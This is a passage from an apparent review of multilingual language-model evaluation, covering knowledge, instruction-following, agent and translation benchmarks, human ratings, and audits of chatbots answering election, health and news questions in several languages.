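Tests of knowledge show a different pattern from tests of reasoning. ECLeKTic, the third test that Bajpai and colleagues used, takes its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. One German question is which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was in. Models answer each question in all twelve languages without a search engine. The gap is between the article's language and the other eleven, and models often do worse in English than in the article's language.

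Gemini 3 Flash answered 68.5% of the questions correctly in the article's language and 60.5% in other languages. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 55.5% and 45.2%. A model can therefore learn a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another. This happens more often when the languages use different scripts. The average HAT across all models was 79 for languages that share the article's script and 62 for the others. Script made almost no difference on MGSMv2 and MMLU-ProX-Lite.

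Here too, thinking reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap from 13.3 to 6.4 points. A chatbot with a search engine could look up many of these facts, so Bajpai and colleagues consider this gap less important in practice.

### Instructions that a program can check

Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, tested whether models obey simple rules in 14 Indic languages. They adapted IFEval, an English test whose requests contain rules such as "include this word", "write four paragraphs" or "answer in JSON", a data format. A request counts as passed only if the reply obeys every rule in it. The comparison with English uses 321 requests that native speakers approved in all 14 languages. These are the pass rates of some of the models, in percent:

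| Model | English | Average of 14 languages | Hindi | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3 | 38.8 | 70.4 | 29.9 |

GPT-5 loses 6 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B loses 43. In the Qwen3 family, turning on thinking raised scores by roughly 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap with English at nearly every model size.

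Models generally followed format rules and avoided forbidden words, but they were much worse at including required words. Real difficulty with vocabulary probably explains some of this, but replying in the wrong language would produce the same pattern. An English reply to a Hindi request can have the right number of bullet points and contains no forbidden Hindi words, but it fails a rule that requires a Hindi word.

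The choice of language also causes failures in the other direction, when a request in an Indic language requires a reply in English, for example in capital letters. For Hindi, this type of rule had the largest gap, 28 points, compared with 11 to 16 for the other types. Models often replied in the language of the request, or switched to English without using capitals.

A second set of requests shows that following such rules is a poor measure of an answer's quality. Jayakumar and colleagues based these requests on texts originally written in each language, so there is no English version to compare. Llama 3.1 8B passed 64.1% of them and Gemini 3 Pro passed 62.6%, though few people would conclude that the small Llama model writes better Hindi or Tamil.

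### Whether a second copy of the model can use the text

Researchers can test longer texts without a judge by checking whether a model can use them to complete a task. *MUG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) had two copies of the same model work together in 30 languages. In a word game, one copy knows a hidden word, and the other has to find it in a list of 100 by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions in, say, Swahili. The first copy answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" in English. In a programming task, one copy describes a short Python function in Swahili, the other rebuilds it from the description, and a program tests whether the new function works. In a third task, one copy asks questions about a passage that only the other can see.

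Replies in the wrong language count as failures, so they lower the scores along with unclear replies. The table gives success rates in percent, with ten languages in each group. The high-resource group includes English.

| Model and task | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word game | 75.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, word game | 72.1 | 53.9 | 40.6 | 11.0 |
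| GPT-4o, programming | 88.4 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, programming | 84.8 | 87.6 | 84.2 | 49.3 |

These models date from 2024, and current ones would do better, but the results are still useful for showing how much the task matters. In high-resource languages, both models look equally good on the programming task, where they score near the ceiling, but they differ by 19 points on the word game. The word game is too hard for weaker models, which leaves little room for a gap. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 25.0% of the time in English and 5.0% in low-resource languages.

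When one copy of a model writes a text and a second copy has to work from it, a failure doesn't show whether the first wrote badly or the second misread a good text. Success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both copies share the same habits. If one describes a function in Russian with phrases translated word for word from English, the other will probably understand them better than a Russian programmer would.

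### Agents in eleven languages

Most tests of agents are in English, including those that developers run themselves. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) looked at system cards, the reports that laboratories publish about new models. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card contains no multilingual results. They cite the Claude Opus 4.7 card as an example of the usual practice of testing other languages mainly with single questions about knowledge.

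A translated version of Gaia2, published in August 2026, tests an agent that uses email, a calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. A typical task is to save 13 apartments, calculate their average price and email it to a broker. The roughly 640 tasks test searching, carrying out instructions, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. Gemma 4 31B translated them into Spanish, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. A list of fixed translations kept names consistent, so that an email mentioned in the request had the same title in the inbox.

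To grade a run, a program compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with the actions the task requires. The wording of messages still goes to a judge model, GPT-OSS 120B. On 153 recorded runs in which the judge's opinion mattered, its agreement with human graders ranged from a kappa of 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Chinese. An agent solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

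| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

All seven agents did better in English, and most did worst in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Allowing three attempts is generous, because a user normally asks once. On a single attempt, Claude's gap was 14.0 points. Nearly all of its additional failures outside English came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing messages that the judge rejected. In other languages, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi also used a larger share of their actions to look things up and a smaller share to make changes.

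In a separate run in Italian, Japanese and Turkish, raising Claude's reasoning effort from high to the next setting reduced its average gap only slightly, from 9.2 to 7.8 points.

Larger models did better in every language but didn't close the gap with English. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 on single attempts, and the gap grew from 8.1 percentage points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. This growth is partly a floor effect, because the smallest model solved only 17.8% of the tasks in English, which left little room for a gap. The success rate in the other languages was 54% of the English rate for the smallest model and 60% to 62% for the three larger ones.

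### How much of the agents' gap comes from the model

A failed task in Hindi may be the fault of the agent, the translation or the grading. Caciolai and colleagues estimated the share of each, using only Claude Opus 4.7's runs. After removing technical breakdowns, they took tasks that Claude had solved in English and failed in another language. A diagnostic model read the records of each failed run next to those of a successful English run and worked through three possibilities in order:

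- If the translation had changed the task or its expected answer, the cause was a translation defect.
- If Claude had done the right thing and the grading rejected it, the cause was the verifier, meaning the program and judge model together.
- If the task was fair and Claude still made a mistake, the cause was the agent.

One translation defect was in a request to find events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as "job titles", so Claude searched for people's positions. In one verifier error, the judge rejected a Spanish message for misspelling "Dupont", although Claude had spelled it correctly. In one agent error, Claude noted in its reasoning during a Spanish run that it had to save some apartments, but didn't save them.

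The causes differed a good deal between tasks that Claude never solved in the other language and tasks that it solved on some attempts:

| Tasks in the other language | Translation | Verifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Solved on some attempts | 12% | 13% | 75% |

This makes sense, since a bad translation affects every attempt at a task, while a careless mistake affects only one. Caciolai and colleagues weighted the two rows by their shares of failed runs, roughly 48% and 52%. Translation defects therefore account for 0.48 × 59% + 0.52 × 12%, or about 35%, of failed runs. The agent accounts for 55% and the verifier for 10%.

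Five language experts reviewed 140 of the diagnoses and confirmed 91% of them overall but only 68% in Japanese, where they blamed the translation more often. They saw each diagnosis before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The 55% probably overstates the effect of language on Claude's performance. Claude is also inconsistent in English, so some of its failures in Hindi would have happened on another English attempt. Across 6,056 combinations of task and language, it did worse than in English in 1,798 and better in 720. The diagnosis cannot separate these ordinary slips from mistakes that the language caused. The program also fails an agent that corrects its own mistake, because the number of actions is then wrong, and the diagnosis attributes many of these failures to the agent.

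The shares also describe failed runs, whereas the gaps of 8.8 to 18.4 points count a task as lost only if every attempt fails. Translation matters more by that standard. Claude solved 817 of the combinations in English but never in the other language, and 320 in the other language but never in English, a net loss of 497, or 8.2 points. If the diagnosed rates hold for the 817, translation defects account for about 318 of them. Better translations could therefore close up to about 5 of the 8.2 points.

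The other agents received the same translations. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that defects made 6.4% of combinations unsolvable, which can lower any agent's score by only about 6 points. Most of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B's 18.4-point gap must have another cause, though a weaker agent may also fail on clumsy wording that Claude could still interpret.

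## What human raters and studies of deployed chatbots find

Native speakers notice faults that programs and judge models easily miss. A Russian reader finds «взять душ», a literal translation of "take a shower", unnatural, sees that a letter to a landlord uses the informal «ты» instead of «вы», and knows whether local shops sell the flour in a recipe.

Human ratings can also be hard to compare across languages. Few people can grade answers equally well in English, Russian and Swahili, so each language needs its own raters, who may use the scale differently. If Russian raters are stricter than American ones, answers of the same quality might get a 3 in Russian and a 4 in English. This distorts the measured gap in the same way as a judge model that shifts every score in one language. An average of 4.1 in English and 3.6 in Russian is therefore weak evidence of a gap unless the two groups' ratings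 have been calibrated against each other.

### Human ratings in 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a dataset presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, contains native speakers' ratings of answers in 47 language varieties, including four kinds of English. The researchers wrote request templates in English, such as a question about helping a host family prepare for a holiday. Native speakers from each region translated them and filled in local details. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, some with web search, supplied the answers. The dataset has 6,423 requests with two answers each, and 81,014 annotations.

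Each request tests one of four qualities, which raters graded from 1 to 5:

| Quality | What raters judged | Mean rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar, coherence and clarity | 4.01 | 0.82 |
| Tone | Whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | 3.48 | 0.86 |
| Localized tone | Whether it suits local manners and expressions | 3.89 | 0.83 |
| Localized factuality | Whether it is correct, complete and relevant to the place | 3.82 | 0.84 |

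Under the guidelines for localized factuality, an answer loses points if it explains basic local customs to people who live there.

The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these values are high. The researchers had to improve their method to reach this level. In a pilot, they rated answers for localized tone in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, and only 75% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other. With clearer guidelines, better prompts and screening tests for raters, the overall figure rose to 84%, although it fell in Italian.

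Alpha is similar across languages, from 0.79 in Russian and Czech to 0.85 in Swahili and Gujarati. But raters could still be stricter in some languages than in others, because raters can agree with each other even when every one of them is too generous. The requests also differ between countries, and a Kenyan holiday may be harder for a model to write about than a German one. *MENLO* is therefore better evidence about how well judge models agree with people than about the size of the gap with English.

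To measure that agreement, Whitehouse and colleagues had judge models grade the answers and checked how often the grades ranked each pair the same way as the human ratings, including ties. Random guessing among win, loss and tie would be right a third of the time. GPT-4.1 was right for 41.7% of pairs when it graded answers one at a time and 59.2% when it graded both together. Training on the human ratings raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 56.3% to 62.6%, which the researchers describe as comparable to human raters. Judges did worst on localized factuality. A small trained judge matched the human ratings on 82% of Turkish pairs but only 38% of Bengali ones.

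The researchers then used this small judge to train Qwen3 4B to write better answers. In ten languages, human raters scored the new answers 0.36 points higher than the old ones, while the Llama 4 Scout judge scored them 0.86 points higher. The researchers suspect that judges reward an exaggerated imitation of native style. An improvement measured only by a judge model may therefore seem smaller to people who read the language.

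### Tests that put languages on one scale

To check whether a test is equally hard in every language, researchers can give it to people as well as models. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) adapted an English test of understanding short scenarios into 11 other languages and gave each version to speakers of that language. People answered between 94% and 98% of the questions correctly, depending on the language, so no version was much harder than the others.

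On a test of whether models understand a short text, GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. Japanese speakers scored 98%, so a bad translation is unlikely to explain the model's low score in Japanese. English wasn't the best language for any of the three models tested, though Grok-3 did about as well in English as in Spanish. Because the test covers only comprehension, it can't show in which language models give the best advice.

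Another method is to have people rate only English text. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five recent models an article in one of 18 languages and asked questions about it in English. The models had to answer in English too, so only the language of the article varied. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in many languages that other tests leave out, such as Fon and Ayacucho Quechua.

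A program scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On the more demanding questions, the average was 0.456 with English articles, 0.395 with Portuguese articles and about 0.378 with articles in the other 16 languages, 17% lower than with English. This gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.062) and largest for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.101).

Counting shared words may exaggerate this gap. Another model wrote the questions and reference answers from the English articles, so a model given the English version could reuse the exact words, but one given the Portuguese version could not. This would help explain why Portuguese, which has plenty of training text, already shows most of the gap. It also fits the finding that the gap was 0.242 for questions about facts stated in the article but only 0.044 for questions about its purpose. However, da Silva and Eicher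 report that measures less tied to exact wording also showed a loss.

Human raters can accept different wording, so their judgments are a useful check. Native English speakers compared pairs of unlabelled answers by the same model to the same question. One answer was based on an article in a higher-resource language and the other on a version in a lower-resource language. The raters chose a winner 138 times, and preferred the answer from the higher-resource article in 85 of these cases (61.6%). Adjusting for repeated judgments by the same people and of the same pairs raises the estimate to 65.5% (95% confidence interval 55.8% to 74.1%).

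This is a modest preference. Raters would produce the same figure if they saw a real advantage in 23.2% of cases and chose at random in the rest:

0.232 × 100% + 0.768 × 50% = 61.6%

When raters graded single answers for adequacy, they hardly agreed (alpha = 0.072). Most grades were near the top of the scale, which left few clear differences to agree on. The comparisons are fairly good evidence that answers get worse when the article is in a lower-resource language, but the grades can't show how much worse.

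The finding matters when someone asks in English about a Nepali contract, or when a chatbot searches Nepali web pages. All the answers were in English, so the finding doesn't show that models write worse answers in Nepali than in English. If a user writes in Nepali, the model might both miss part of the source and answer in poor Nepali.

### Which tests match users' preferences

LMArena is a website that rates models by having people enter their own requests and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compares these ratings with scores on two common multilingual benchmarks and the paper's own translation test. The comparison covers six variants of three models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without thinking.

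| Test | Rank correlation with LMArena |
|---|---|
| MT-AIME24, translated competition mathematics | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE, multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 |

Thinking greatly improved scores on the first two tests, but users often didn't prefer the answers it produced. The models' ranking on MT-AIME24 closely matched their ranking in an English mathematics competition (correlation 0.94), and their INCLUDE ranking was similar to that on an English knowledge test (0.83). A review of the mistakes made by the thinking version of Qwen3 found that most came from bad reasoning or a missing fact, not from misunderstanding the question.

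These benchmarks therefore seem to be a poor guide to which model writes the best German. The criticism applies less when comparing one model's scores in English and German, because the model's mathematical ability affects both.

Six variants is also a very small sample. A rank correlation of 0.94 among six means the two rankings differ only by one swapped pair of neighbours, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. But a correlation of −0.09 doesn't rule out a moderate positive relationship across more models.

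In a round-trip test, a model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge model compares the result with the original. The judge reads only English, so it doesn't need to be good at the language being tested. Each text starts with 100 points and loses 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. It passes if it has at least 80 points left.

This method can miss errors because the second translation can undo the mistakes of the first. If a model translates a sourdough "starter" as «стартер», the car part, it may well translate it back as "starter". The final English text then looks perfect even though the Russian was wrong. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 480 cases with idioms, ambiguous words and similar difficulties. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main test, but this doesn't show that the intermediate translations were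 natural.

The main test has each text translated through four languages and then back into English. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of the time on chains of high-resource languages and 59.2% on the two chains that include low-resource ones, such as Hausa and Guarani. Qwen3 235B without thinking fell from 67.7% to 0.2%. One language that a model handles badly can make a whole chain fail, so these figures don't measure the quality of its answers in any single language.

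Like win rates, LMArena's votes only compare models with each other, so they can't measure a quality gap either.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

Studies of deployed chatbots come closer to what the public gets, since these systems can search the web. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six companies' free default models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether people can vote by mail, and five leading questions built around disputed claims about elections. They asked every question in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 answers.

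To grade the ordinary questions, the researchers first compiled full answers from official sources. A language model compared each chatbot's answer with this reference and flagged possible errors, and then seven analysts assigned the grades. The lowest two grades, for outdated and for wrong answers, share a row here:

| Grade | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
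| Correct at its core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

Almost two-thirds of the loss in Spanish came from incomplete answers. Some left out a deadline or didn't mention that a voter without the required identification may be able to cast a provisional ballot. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation caused other errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

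All six models did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, Grok 4.3 lost 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each lost more than 20. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions per language, once each, so GPT-5.5's small loss could be due to chance, but the larger losses are unlikely to be.

Differences in strictness matter less here than in *MENLO*, because whether an answer leaves out a deadline doesn't depend on how strict the grader is. The analysts also reviewed, side by side, all 300 answers to the 25 questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most. They didn't recheck questions with smaller differences.

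On the leading questions, the models did almost equally well in both languages, rejecting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them. Rejecting a claim is also an easier standard than giving every detail a voter needs. An answer can call a story about fraud false without saying where to find reliable information. Spanish answers pointed users to official sources 69% of the time, compared with 81% for English answers.

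Part of the gap on ordinary questions may come from how the systems search. Only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish ones had no citations. If the shares were the same for ordinary questions, and 10% of the uncited Spanish answers were complete, the rest of the Spanish answers would be complete 64% of the time:

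(55% − 1/6 × 10%) / (5/6) = 64%

By a rough estimate, the gap among answers with citations would then be 6 to 9 points instead of 16. However, the systems may have skipped the search more often on questions that were hard for other reasons.

The sources a search finds may also affect answer quality. ISD reports that de la Fuente cited the smaller number of Spanish sources as one possible reason for the gap. The mix of government, news and other sources was similar in both languages, but two government pages can differ in how complete and current they are.

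### Health and news questions

*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared 276 English and Arabic answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with a medical guideline for people with diabetes who fast. Like the ISD study, it graded answers against a fixed reference. An answer scored 2 if it fully followed the guideline, 1 if it partly did, and 0 if it conflicted with it or was unsafe:

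| Chatbot | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| Gemini | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| Copilot | 1.78 | 1.67 |

ChatGPT did better in Arabic, and the other two chatbots did better in English. Each average is based on about 46 answers, so all three differences could be due to chance. Averaged over the chatbots, the English answers scored only 0.05 points higher. The subject may have helped the Arabic answers, since people have probably written a good deal about fasting in Arabic.

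In other health studies, chatbots more often did better in English. In *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses* (Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues, 2026), experts rated seven chatbots' answers about dentures and scored the English answers higher than the Turkish ones. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found higher scores in English than in German for almost every chatbot. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found that English answers about dental emergencies were slightly more accurate than Arabic and Chinese ones.

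An accurate answer can still fail the user in other ways. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) found that 62.1% of a chatbot's answers to Nepali users were accurate, but only 35.1% of the conversations met every requirement, which also included relevance, safety, reasonable length and replying in the language of the question. The study did not compare these results with English, so the figures don't measure a gap between languages.

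News questions can produce much larger differences. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses contained a false claim or gave no answer. False claims were more common in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. A shortage of training text is an unlikely explanation for the Russian and Chinese results, because those languages have a great deal of text online. What people publish about the news in each language probably matters more.

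### Realism against control

Da Silva and Eicher kept the question, the model and the reply language the same, so they could attribute the difference in their results to the language of the article. In a live chatbot, the language of a question can change whether the system searches, which pages it finds, how well it understands them and how well it writes the answer. An audit measures the combined result, which is what a user needs to know, but it can't show which step failed.

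Audits are also not fully realistic, although realism is the reason to run them. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through a developer interface with web search on, whereas the companies' own apps may add instructions or safeguards. They also chose states with disputed or recently changed election rules, where outdated answers are more likely. Their 16-point gap therefore isn't an estimate for the whole country, let alone for other subjects.

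Testing the apps themselves creates different problems. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources chatbots cite for mental health questions, used free products without logging in, which limited what the researchers could record about the models behind the answers. They asked only three questions in each language other than English, and they asked from the United States, which may have affected the sources the products found. A company can also change its product at any time, so a later audit may get different results with the same questions.

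Researchers could partly control for differences in search results by saving the pages a chatbot finds for each question and giving the model the same pages with both the English and Spanish versions. If the gap disappeared, the search would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the model would be using the same information less well in Spanish.
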